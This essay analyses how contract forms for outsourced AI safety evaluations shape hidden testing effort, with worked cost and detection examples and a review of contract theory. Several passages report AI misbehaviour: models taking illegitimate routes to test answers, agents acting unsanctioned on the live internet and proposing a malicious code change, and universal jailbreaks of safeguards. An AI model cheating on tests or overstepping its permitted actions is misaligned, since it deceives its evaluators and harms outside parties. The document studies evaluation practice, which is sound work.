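# How contract form shapes effort in outsourced AI safety evaluations

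## What is bought in an outside safety evaluation, and how can it be priced?

A third-party evaluation of an AI model is a test or review by an organisation outside the company that built it, usually shortly before or after the model's release. The evaluator looks for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the safeguards. Both AI developers and governments pay for this work. They receive a report, but cannot easily see how hard the testers looked. This matters most for a null result, a report that finds no dangerous ability or weakness in the safeguards, because a cursory search of an unsafe model can produce much the same report as a thorough search of a safe one.

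The way a buyer pays for a safety evaluation may affect how much testing the buyer gets. Economists have studied this problem for decades in other trades, but no study appears to have measured it for AI evaluators. Most of the evidence comes from purchases of weapons, public works, public services and inspections, so applying it to AI is a matter of inference. That requires knowing what the buyer of an evaluation is buying and what forms the payment can take.

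### What an evaluator delivers

A capability test measures what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies how far AI models can work on their own, began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard suite of software tasks. OpenAI supplied the finished model, its raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) and a guide to setting up the software around it. METR reported that, even with a fixed set of tasks, the measurement depended heavily on choices it had to make in the analysis. Capability tests also need elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training or computing time to get a model to show the most it can do. Elicitation has no natural end, because another week of it might raise the score a lot or not at all, and nobody can know which in advance.

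Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail so the developer can fix the faults. Red-teamers write prompts that get round a model's training to refuse, spread a harmful request over a long conversation, or look for cases where two safety rules conflict. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that the outcome depends heavily on how skilled, creative and thorough the testers are, and that even expert teams may miss a new kind of attack. A safeguard test can be narrower, checking only whether one protection, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, works as the developer claims.

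Some evaluators run no tests and instead review a safety case, which is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. METR (2026) did this for the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI models automating research and development. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its model evaluations or reviews, so these are examples of the work but not of the pricing. A review can also cover the developer's test methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it, then asked outside assessors to criticise the procedure over several weeks, because few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat it. A reviewer who only reads about a test will not catch a bug that shows up only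 when someone runs it.

*Product Characteristics, Market Conditions and Contract Type* (Brown, Kim and Roberts, 2015), a study of US defence purchasing, lists several ways a buyer can specify a product in advance. In its example, a tanker aircraft, the buyer can specify the inputs (steel), the task (refuelling other planes in flight), the output (gallons of extra fuel) or the outcome (how much farther the air force can fly).

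The inputs to an AI evaluation are easy to specify in a contract. The buyer can fix the number of staff, the hours, the computing budget and the access to the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed to place evaluators inside OpenAI, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists a team of six, a period of four months and four areas to examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives six weeks on site for a review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Tasks are sometimes easy to specify too. For example, a buyer can order a rerun of a named test with identical prompts and scoring. The output is a report on certain topics by a certain date. The outcome is harder to specify. The buyer wants a true account of the worst thing the model can do, but it cannot write the right answer into the contract because it needs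 the test to find that answer.

Economists call quality non-contractible when the parties cannot describe and prove it well enough to enforce it. In an evaluation, much of this quality depends on hidden effort, the testing work that affects the result but that the buyer can neither observe nor prove. For example, the buyer cannot tell whether the red-teamers followed up an odd response on day three or just noted it and moved on. This creates moral hazard, because a party whose effort is hidden has a reason to supply less of it when someone else bears most of the harm from a shortfall. Brown and colleagues describe two ways a seller can exploit gaps in a contract: letting quality drop or running up charges. Which one is profitable depends on the form of the contract. Even an honest, conscientious team has to decide whether one more day on a stubborn model is worth it, and will consider the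 price of that day.

### The forms of payment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Contract types are better documented in government purchasing. Part 16 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases, defines the main ones, and although it does not bind private AI developers, its definitions can describe their contracts too.

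Part 16 is changing, and the working version is the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council's *FAR Overhaul*. Since 16 March 2026, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* has required defence buyers to use the overhaul text instead of the codified one. The council's notice *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026) records a further revision on 1 July 2026, which carries out an executive order making fixed prices the default. Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* that formal rulemaking is still to come.

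Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the seller gets an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so it keeps any savings and absorbs any overspending. The firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort term contract, also in Part 16, seems designed for research. The buyer pays a fixed amount for a specified level of effort over a stated period. The seller usually delivers a report, but the buyer is paying for the effort, not the results. The two contracts are easy to confuse because both have a fixed price, but they create quite different duties. Below, "fixed price" on its own means a fixed price for the report.

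Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer repays the seller's allowable costs up to an estimated total, which the seller exceeds at its own risk unless the buyer approves. The contract is called cost-plus if the buyer also pays a fee. In the usual form, cost-plus-fixed-fee, the parties agree on the fee at the start and it does not change with actual cost. The completion form normally requires the seller to deliver an end product, such as a final report, to earn the whole fee, while the term form requires it to work at a specified level for a specified time. Federal buyers may not set the fee as a percentage of cost, because every wasted dollar would then add to the seller's profit.

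A labour-hour contract pays a fixed hourly rate that covers wages, overhead and profit. A time-and-materials contract also pays for materials. *FAR Overhaul* counts computer usage charges as materials, so an evaluator that buys its own computing time would probably need a time-and-materials contract.

Brown and colleagues examined more than 2,000 Defense Department contracts from fiscal years 2004 to 2008 and found that buyers match contract form to product, using fixed prices for things that are easy to specify and cost reimbursement for things that are not. This finding does not show how the contracts affected the work.

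Incentive contracts sit between a fixed price and cost-plus. The parties agree a target cost and a target profit, and then share any saving or overrun by a formula:

profit = target profit + cost share × (target cost − actual cost)

The cost share is the fraction of each dollar saved or overspent that the seller keeps or bears. A cost share of 1 gives a fixed-price contract, and a cost share of 0 gives a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. Real contracts limit this sharing. A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract has a minimum and a maximum fee. A fixed-price incentive contract has a price ceiling, and the seller bears all costs above it. Part 16 also allows incentives for measured performance, such as a missile's range or an aircraft's speed, but there is no comparable measure of thoroughness in testing.

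An award fee is a bonus that the buyer alone sets, by judgment. Part 16 reserves it for work too complex or uncertain for objective targets agreed in advance, which is a fair description of red-teaming. A seller whose overall performance is below satisfactory earns none of it. An AI developer could use an award fee to reward careful documentation, or candour about what the testers did not try, but it would still be judging only the part of the work it can see.

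Two further arrangements, grants and bounties, fall outside Part 16. With a grant, a funder supports work towards some purpose without ordering a product for its own use. The effect on effort depends a good deal on the terms, because a grantee that may keep unspent money is in much the same position as a fixed-price seller, while one that must return it is closer to cost reimbursement without a fee. A bounty pays a set amount for each fault that meets stated conditions, so a tester who finds no such fault is paid nothing for the hours worked.

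### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer hires an evaluator to test a new model, and both expect the job to take 1,000 expert hours. Each hour costs the evaluator $200, so the target cost is $200,000, and the fee is $20,000. The developer would pay $220,000 under a fixed-price contract, or the equivalent rate of $220 per hour under a labour-hour contract.

Now suppose that the evaluator works only 400 hours, finds nothing, and hands in a report that the developer accepts because it cannot distinguish it from the report of a full search. The evaluator has spent $80,000, and it bills honestly. Its profit depends entirely on the contract:

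| Contract | Buyer pays | Profit after 1,000 hours | Profit after 400 hours | Gain per skipped hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed price | $220,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 | $200 |
| Incentive, 25% cost share | $130,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Cost-plus, fixed fee | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Labour-hour at $220 | $88,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | −$20 |

The "buyer pays" column is for the 400-hour job. The incentive row comes from the formula: $20,000 + 0.25 × ($200,000 − $80,000) = $50,000. The last column is the change in profit divided by the 600 missing hours. An evaluator that does the whole job earns $20,000 under every contract, so the contracts differ only in what happens when it stops early.

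The figures in the table depend on three assumptions. The first is that the cost-plus contract is a completion contract, where the fee is due on delivery of an acceptable report. Under a term contract, an evaluator that openly logged 400 hours would not have done what it promised. The second is that the maximum fee in the incentive contract is at least $50,000. With a cap of $30,000, the gain would stop growing after 200 skipped hours. The third, which affects every row, is that a skipped hour saves $200. That is too high for salaried staff who would otherwise sit idle and too low for a busy evaluator. If another client would pay $220 for the same hour, every figure in the last column rises by $20, and skipping becomes slightly profitable under cost-plus and neutral at the hourly rate.

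The table also does not rank the contracts. Suppose the model is difficult and an honest job takes 1,200 hours. An evaluator that does the job properly loses $20,000 under the fixed-price contract and makes $10,000 under the incentive contract. If the buyer agrees to raise the ceiling, it makes the usual $20,000 under cost-plus and $24,000 at the hourly rate. The hourly evaluator therefore has a reason to keep testing after it has stopped finding anything. At $220 an hour, its profit is exactly 10% of its labour cost, which gives it the same incentive as the percentage fee that federal buyers may not pay.

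### Skipping hours and falsifying them

The lower rows of the table assume honest billing. Suppose the evaluator works 400 hours under cost-plus but claims 1,000. The developer reimburses $200,000 and adds the $20,000 fee. The evaluator's real cost is $80,000, so its profit is $140,000, the same as under the fixed price. The same false claim also yields $140,000 under the other two forms, because 1,000 claimed hours bring in $220,000 at the hourly rate and make the reported cost equal the target cost under the incentive contract.

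The contract form changes what an evaluator has to do to get paid without doing all the work. Under a fixed price for a report, it can just stop working. It doesn't have to report its hours, so it need not lie about them, and if the report meets the written specification, it may not even have broken the contract. Under cost-plus, it has to invent 600 hours of work and put them in its accounts. *FAR Overhaul* makes it a condition of cost-reimbursement contracts that the seller's accounting system can separate out the costs of the particular job, which gives an auditor something to check. Payroll records can contradict a false timesheet, and so can the developer's logs of when the evaluator used the model. A level-of-effort contract has a fixed price but is like cost-plus here, because the buyer is paying for hours and the evaluator has to lie to hide that they are missing.

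An audit of this sort can establish that someone worked the hours, but it is much less able to establish that the work was good. An evaluator could assign junior staff to rerun familiar prompts for 1,000 hours, bill every hour truthfully and pass the audit.

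## Why is testing effort hard for the buyer to see?

When an evaluator reports a dangerous ability, the developer can confirm it by rerunning the test. But rerunning the tests behind a null result only repeats it, whether the model is safe or the search was shallow. The developer has to know how the evaluator searched to tell which is true.

Experts put hours into the search, decide how many attempts the model gets at each task and how much computing it may use on each attempt, and work on elicitation. Someone then has to read the transcripts of what the model wrote and did, and follow up anything odd. The developer can measure some of this effort from its own servers, but the parts that depend most on the tester's judgment are the hardest for it to measure.

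### Attempts and computing budget

Developers measure the use of their models in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A developer that hosts the model being tested can therefore count how many tokens the evaluator used, which matters because scores depend on how much the evaluator used the model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's results depend on the amount of computation it can use during a test. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, using tasks from five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and other expert subjects. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right,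 and five times without. Each attempt had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which is ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. The paper also draws on AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the number of models to 12.

Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on tests of cybersecurity, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects). Gains on the other tests were smaller. The FrontierMath curve is rough because it is based on only 12 tasks. The researchers deliberately kept their techniques simple, so an evaluator that tailored its methods to each test could probably get higher scores from the same models.

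AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the effect of larger token budgets by the length of task a model can handle, based on how long a skilled person would need. With 2.5 million tokens, the newest models could complete cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours four times out of five, and with 50 million tokens this rose to roughly 14 hours. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to finish a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. More computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A buyer therefore has no single figure for how many tokens are enough.

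Tokens are also fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five runs of each of the 71 cyber tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550 per model, which buys about 18 expert hours in the worked example. An evaluator that wants to save money would do better to cut people's time rather than tokens, and people's time is also harder for the developer to check.

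A token count is an ambiguous measure of effort. An evaluator can pad it with familiar prompts, just as it can pad a timesheet, but can also have a good reason for a low count. For example, AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends testing once an estimate is precise or stable enough. To tell these cases apart, the developer would have to read the evaluator's prompts, which it sometimes cannot do. OpenAI offers outside assessors zero data retention where they need it, meaning it does not store the prompts or the model's replies. This can keep the test questions secret, but it also removes the developer's best evidence of what the evaluator tried.

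### Elicitation, reading and following up

Two evaluators can spend the same amount on tokens and still reach different conclusions. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and surrounding software of one leading model. The model's score on a development set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved setup needed. An evaluator that skipped those two weeks could have reported the same tasks and the same number of runs, but a lower score.

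Elicitation leaves some traces, since the evaluator's files may hold successive versions of its prompts and tools. These versions show which ideas the testers tried, but not whether the testers had run out of good ideas or had simply stopped.

Reading transcripts leaves even fewer traces, and there is a lot to read. In October 2025, AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* described a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting those 71 cyber tasks. Many were as long as a novel. One model refused to cooperate in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse filter in 30%. Several tended to declare hard tasks impossible and give up. In a plain pass rate, all of this would have looked like inability.

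Reading 6,390 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 1,065 hours, more than the whole job in the worked example. Software can scan them, but a person still has to check what it flags. Reading can also create more work, so an evaluator short of time has some reason to avoid it. AISI notes in its guidance on the method that many refusals could be a reason to try further elicitation, and that a problem with the model's tools might mean changing the test environment.

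*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how wrong a score can be when nobody reads the transcripts. In a benchmark where AI agents handle requests from simulated airline customers, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeeded on all five of five tries. The paper also collects cases from other evaluators, including a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. The airline tasks are very different from tests of dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons development, but a broken task or a faulty scoring rule would lower scores on those tests in the same way.

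Careless reading of transcripts can also raise a score if it misses cheating. AISI found that models in its cyber tests took illegitimate routes to the answer, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes.

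Following up on oddities may be the least visible kind of testing effort. In late July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber test began acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. Within minutes of a security alert, AISI staff started reviewing the agents' activity, and they soon found a malicious change that one agent had proposed to a public software project. They stopped the tests and then reviewed the full set of runs. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts. In this case an alert forced staff to follow up, but more often the only sign is a strange line deep in a long transcript, and there is no record if a tester ignores it.

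### How long a serious fault takes to find

A buyer could specify how many hours of testing are enough, and audit the timesheets, only if serious faults usually took a known time to find. AISI's work on jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards, suggests that the time varies enormously. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long an expert needed to find and apply a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, on two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the earlier model took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than 7 hours and a new technique. These are only two models, and the later one had stronger safeguards, so the figures are not industry averages.

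The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies put the search at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that commissioned an afternoon of testing could get a report of a successful jailbreak or a clean report, depending on which subject the testers picked.

At the time of the trends report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But according to Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding one. Anthropic still expected that someone eventually would. It issued the statement because the US government had ordered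 it to suspend foreign access to the model, apparently over a narrower bypass that came to light after launch. Anthropic was arguing that this bypass was minor, so its account is not neutral. Even so, it did not treat thousands of hours without a finding as proof that no fault exists.

Developers can also automate their searches. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to look for universal jailbreaks this way. The total is easy to count and publish, but a reader cannot tell from it how varied the attacks were, or whether the last 100,000 hours included any new ones.

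### The worked example: what a null result is worth

A small model makes it possible to put numbers on the problem. Return to the invented evaluator, which should work 1,000 hours but may stop after 400. Suppose that one model in five has a serious fault, and that the chance of missing the fault halves with every 300 hours of testing:

chance of a miss = 2^(−hours / 300)

The evaluator catches the fault about 90% of the time after 1,000 hours of testing, but only 60% of the time after 400 hours.

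Suppose 1,000 models are tested this way and 200 have the fault. The full search finds the fault in 180 and misses it in 20. The developer gets null results for those 20 and for the 800 sound models, so the risk that a model with a null result has the fault is 20 in 820, or 2.4%. The short search misses 79, which raises that risk to 79 in 879, or 9.0%. A null report from the short search is therefore worth much less than one from the full search, though the two may read exactly the same.

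The developer would need many engagements to tell from evaluators' results which one is more thorough. The thorough evaluator reports a fault in 18% of its engagements and the other in 12%. Because both usually find nothing, the difference is hard to distinguish from chance. The usual statistical standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. Meeting that standard would take about 565 engagements with each evaluator. A developer that gave each of them ten models a year would need more than 50 years.

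Even if every missed fault came to light after release, the developer would need many engagements to tell an evaluator that catches 90% of faults from one that catches 60%. It would then know which models had been faulty and could compare the catch rates directly, but the comparison would take about 32 faulty models per evaluator. Since only one model in five has a fault, that means about 160 engagements each. A developer could plant faults itself instead of waiting for them to occur.

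The 300-hour figure is invented, and the AISI results suggest that real values differ widely between models. The table shows what happens as faults become easier or harder to find, with everything else the same.

| Hours that halve the chance of a miss | Caught in 1,000 hours | Caught in 400 hours | Risk left by a null result, 1,000 hours | Risk left by a null result, 400 hours | Engagements needed with each evaluator |
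|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99.9% | 94% | 0.02% | 1.5% | 16,200 |
| 300 | 90% | 60% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 565 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 24% | 11.1% | 15.9% | 405 |
| 3,000 | 21% | 9% | 16.6% | 18.6% | 805 |

If faults are easy to find, skipping hours does little harm and almost never shows up in the results. If faults are very hard to find, even working the full 1,000 hours only lowers the risk from 20% to 16.6%, so the developer gets little for its money whichever evaluator it hires. Skipping does the most damage when faults are moderately hard to find, because the evaluator would often have found the fault in the 600 hours it skipped. Even in the most favourable row, the developer would need about 405 engagements with each evaluator to notice the difference.

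It also matters how common faults are. If only one model in twenty had a fault, the 565 engagements would become about 2,560. Universal jailbreaks are at the other extreme, since AISI had found them in every system by the end of 2025. If every model has a fault, a null result cannot lower the estimated risk. It shows only that the fault takes longer to find than the time the testers spent, which is still useful to a developer that wants to make attacks difficult.

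The analysis assumes that an AI model has one serious fault or none, and that testers recognise and report the fault when they meet it and never raise a false alarm. It also assumes that every hour of testing has the same chance, about 0.23%, of exposing a fault that is still hidden. Real testers probably begin with the methods most likely to work, which would make later hours less productive, although they also learn about the model as they go. The comparison between evaluators also assumes that both receive equally difficult models. If a developer sent its most worrying models to the evaluator it trusted most, it would have trouble separating the evaluator's effort from the models' faults, however long it waited.

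### When the developer sets the limit

An evaluator may also do little testing because the developer gave it little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks with a model. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days, and a longer period lets them design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. The two weeks of elicitation that gained AISI nearly 10 points would not have fitted into the time it had with Sonnet 4.5.

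Evaluators' access can be limited in depth as well as in time. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often restrict evaluators to black-box access, which means they can query the model and read its answers but can't see its internal workings. Evaluators who can reach only the commercial version of a model may also run into usage limits and safeguards that hide what the underlying model can do. These restrictions make false negatives more likely, because evaluators may not have a fair chance of finding a dangerous ability that the model has. OpenAI, however, has given some testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards, and has let several organisations read the models' chain of thought.

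In the worked example, five testers working five eight-hour days have 200 hours in total. They would catch the fault 37% of the time. If they found nothing, a 13.6% risk would remain, which is higher than the risk left by the evaluator who quietly stopped at 400 hours. Yet these five may have worked as hard as anyone could. To fit 1,000 hours into the same week, the evaluator would need 25 testers.

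The developer can see this kind of shortfall because it chose the dates. A regulator or customer reading the published result may not, unless the report states how long the testers had and what they could access. A different form of payment would not fix the shortfall, since an evaluator paid by the hour cannot bill for days when it has no access. A short window also makes it harder to detect whether testers cut their effort. If the five testers had worked only 100 of their 200 hours, they could truthfully have blamed the thin results on the schedule.

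## What does contract theory predict about hidden effort?

A buyer that cannot see how hard an evaluator searches can still work out what the evaluator gains by searching. Contract theorists assume that the seller, here the evaluator, acts in its own interest, and they calculate how much effort it will choose under each form of payment. They reach opposite conclusions about cost-plus contracts, mainly because their models differ on what the buyer can specify in advance and see afterwards.

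### Models in which only the cost is in doubt

In *Bidding for Contracts*, McAfee and McMillan (1986) study a government that invites sealed bids for a task. The bidders expect different costs and may dislike risk. The winner can keep its costs down through effort that the government cannot observe. The government pays by a linear formula, so each extra dollar of cost changes the payment by the same amount.

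A winning bidder that must bear a large share of its costs has a strong reason to economise, but it also charges more for the risk it takes on. A smaller share reduces that charge and makes the bidding more competitive. When the buyer absorbs most of every bidder's costs, the cheapest bidder has less of an advantage over its rivals, and so less room to bid above its own cost. McAfee and McMillan conclude that the best contract is usually an incentive contract and may be a fixed-price contract, but is never cost-plus. Under cost-plus, the winning bidder has no reason to economise, and making it bear even a few cents of each dollar of cost would give it one while adding very little risk.

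In the same year, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model that became a foundation of the economics of regulation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, gives a simplified version in which a government buys a public good from one firm:

cost = type − effort

The firm's type is what the work would cost it without any effort to save money, and effort is what the manager does to reduce that cost. The government sees the final cost but not the type or the effort, so it cannot tell a naturally efficient firm that made little effort from an inefficient one that worked hard. A fixed price would make every firm work hard, but it would have to be high enough for the least efficient firm to accept, so an efficient firm would make a large profit at public expense.

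In Laffont and Tirole's solution, the buyer offers a menu of contracts, and the firm announces the cost it expects and receives a matching cost share. The most efficient firm gets a fixed price, while the others bear only part of their costs and so make less effort to reduce them. Working out the full menu takes information that few buyers have, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a result by William Rogerson that a choice between just two contracts, a fixed price and cost reimbursement, achieves at least three quarters of the possible gain under some simple assumptions.

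In both models the buyer gets the same product whatever it costs to make, but a safety evaluation can cost less because the evaluator did less. An evaluator with better tools might do a full search for $80,000, and one that stops after 400 hours spends the same amount. A menu of contracts might even attract the wrong seller, because an evaluator that plans to stop early will like a fixed price at least as much as an efficient evaluator does.

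### Models in which quality is hidden too

*Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a firm that also chooses its quality. The best contract depends on when customers can judge that quality. If they can judge it before they buy, good quality brings more sales, so the regulator can reward sales and use the share of costs the firm bears only to control costs. If they find out only after buying, a manager who cares mostly about this year's income can let quality fall before sales suffer. A larger cost share then controls costs better but gives the firm more reason to cut quality, so a buyer that cares a lot about quality should choose a small one.

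Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, warns that a seller who bears a larger share of the costs has more incentive to cut quality as well as waste, and advises buyers to monitor quality more closely when that share is large. This is hard for buyers of safety evaluations, who may not learn the quality of a null result even long after paying for it. The number of clients an evaluator has is also a poor guide to quality, because clients may have chosen it for being thorough or for being lenient.

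Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, find that strong incentives can backfire because of how people divide their attention. In one example, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. In the model, any bonus for speed makes the contractor focus only on speed, because nothing else is rewarded. If a job done without care is worthless, the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. This result assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, and will divide their time as the owner asks until they reach it.

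In a less extreme version of the model, doing one task can make the other harder or easier. If the contractor does not mind risk, the best rate of bonus on the measured task is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the buyer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the contractor does more of it. When the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus for the measured task should be less than B₁. When the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be more than B₁. Paying red-teamers for each prompt they send would probably take time away from following up odd replies. Paying them to keep a good log of what they have tried might make the unmeasured work easier, since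 the log helps them see what is left to try.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use "fixed wage" to mean pay that does not depend on what the buyer measures. If the buyer measures cost, a fixed wage is a cost-plus contract, in which the contractor's cost share is zero. This differs from a fixed price for a report, which has a cost share of 1 and so amounts to a large bonus for spending less.

A buyer can also encourage a task by making the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should restrict employees' outside business most tightly when employers cannot measure the employees' main work. A developer could apply this by requiring an evaluator to reserve named staff for the whole engagement. If those staff spent less time testing, the evaluator could not use the spare hours to earn money elsewhere.

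Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should hire a contractor to run a service, such as a prison, instead of running it itself. The manager can work on cutting costs, which usually harms quality, and on improving quality. The contract is too vague to forbid either. A contractor can cut costs without permission, so it continues until the last dollar of effort saves only a dollar. It should stop earlier, when the saving from the last dollar of effort, minus the harm to quality, equals a dollar. For example, a contractor might spend $1,000 working out a shortcut that saves it $10,000 and costs the public $9,500 in lost quality. The contractor gains $9,000, but the public and the contractor together lose $500.

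The contractor, however, has to persuade the government to pay for improvements. In the model, the contractor keeps half of the gain, so it puts too little effort into improving. A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change, which protects quality from harmful cuts but also weakens the incentive to find useful changes. Hart and colleagues conclude that a contractor always has lower costs but may provide better or worse quality.

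An evaluator on a fixed price is in much the same position as the contractor. If it thinks of a quicker way to skim transcripts, it can keep the savings. If it has a promising idea for elicitation that would take another two weeks, it must pay for the work itself or ask the developer for more money.

Hart and colleagues rule out cost sharing because they assume that nobody can prove to a court what the contractor spent. That assumption is too strong for evaluators, because an auditor can at least partly check their hours. Dalen and Moen's *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible* adds cost sharing to the model, but it also allows managers of private firms to run up costs for their own benefit.

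### Why complex projects can favour cost-plus

*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models private construction, where the buyer pays for a design before work begins. A complete design is expensive, but gaps in it lead to changes later. Under a fixed price, the builder has a good reason to keep costs down, but each change requires a costly negotiation over a new price. Under cost-plus, the builder can make the change and bill for it. Complex projects are harder to design completely and so need more changes, which makes cost-plus the better choice for them. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) found that renegotiation costs significantly affected bids for highway repairs, which supports the model's central assumption that renegotiation is costly.

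This seems to contradict McAfee and McMillan, who found that cost-plus is never best, but the two papers assume different kinds of job. In McAfee and McMillan, the government knows what it wants when it invites bids and does not change its mind, so a cost-plus contract only weakens the incentive to economise. In Bajari and Tadelis, the buyer expects to change its mind, and cost-plus makes changes easier. McAfee and McMillan also show that having the contractor bear a small share of the cost is better than having it bear none, while Bajari and Tadelis mostly compare the two extremes, a fixed price and full reimbursement.

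A contract to rerun a named test with the same prompts and scoring is close to the case McAfee and McMillan study. Open-ended red-teaming of an unfinished model is closer to the one Bajari and Tadelis study. Suppose the developer replaces the model in the second week, and the evaluator needs another 200 hours. Under a cost-plus contract, the developer pays another $40,000. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides must negotiate a new price shortly before release, when the developer has no time to hire another evaluator.

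The working-paper version of *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* also gives a reason to avoid contractors altogether for such work, because complex products favour in-house production. But an in-house test lacks the independence that developers and governments hire outsiders to provide.

Bajari and Tadelis's argument does not depend on hidden effort, because both sides can see a change to the design. A cost-plus contract may therefore suit an evaluation for two separate reasons: it makes changes easier to agree on, and it removes the reward for stopping early.

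### A small model of when an evaluator stops

None of these papers deals with a search that may find nothing. The following model, which does not come from the literature, applies their reasoning to the invented evaluator.

The evaluator plans to test for h hours. Each hour costs c, and the evaluator bears a share b of that. Let f(h) be the chance that hour h exposes a fault that the earlier hours missed. Finding a fault is worth R to the evaluator and L to the buyer. R can include a better reputation or the satisfaction of having prevented harm, as well as money from the contract.

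One more hour costs the evaluator b × c and brings an expected gain of R × f(h). Since f(h) falls as the search goes on, the evaluator stops when

R × f(h) = b × c

The buyer pays for the hours in the end, through the price or through reimbursement, so it wants testing to continue until

L × f(h) = c

Both conditions hold at the same number of hours only if

b = R / L

An evaluator that gets a quarter as much from a find as the buyer does should bear a quarter of the cost of looking.

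In the worked example, an hour costs $200, one model in five has a serious fault, and the chance of missing it halves with every 300 hours. Hour 1,000 then has about a 1 in 21,800 chance of exposing a fault, so the buyer should want 1,000 hours if a find is worth about $4.36 million to it. Let R, the value of a find to the evaluator, be a quarter of that, or $1.09 million. Under a fixed price, the evaluator pays the full $200 for each hour, so it stops when an hour's chance of success is still four times as high as the buyer would accept. This happens 600 hours earlier, at 400 hours. If the evaluator pays only 25% of the hourly cost, or $50, it continues to 1,000 hours.

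Under pure cost-plus, another hour costs the evaluator nothing and always has some chance of finding something, so only the estimated total in the contract limits the hours worked. The same is true at the hourly rate of $220, where the evaluator's share of the cost is effectively −10%.

The table gives the number of hours the evaluator chooses for other values of R and b, keeping L at $4.36 million.

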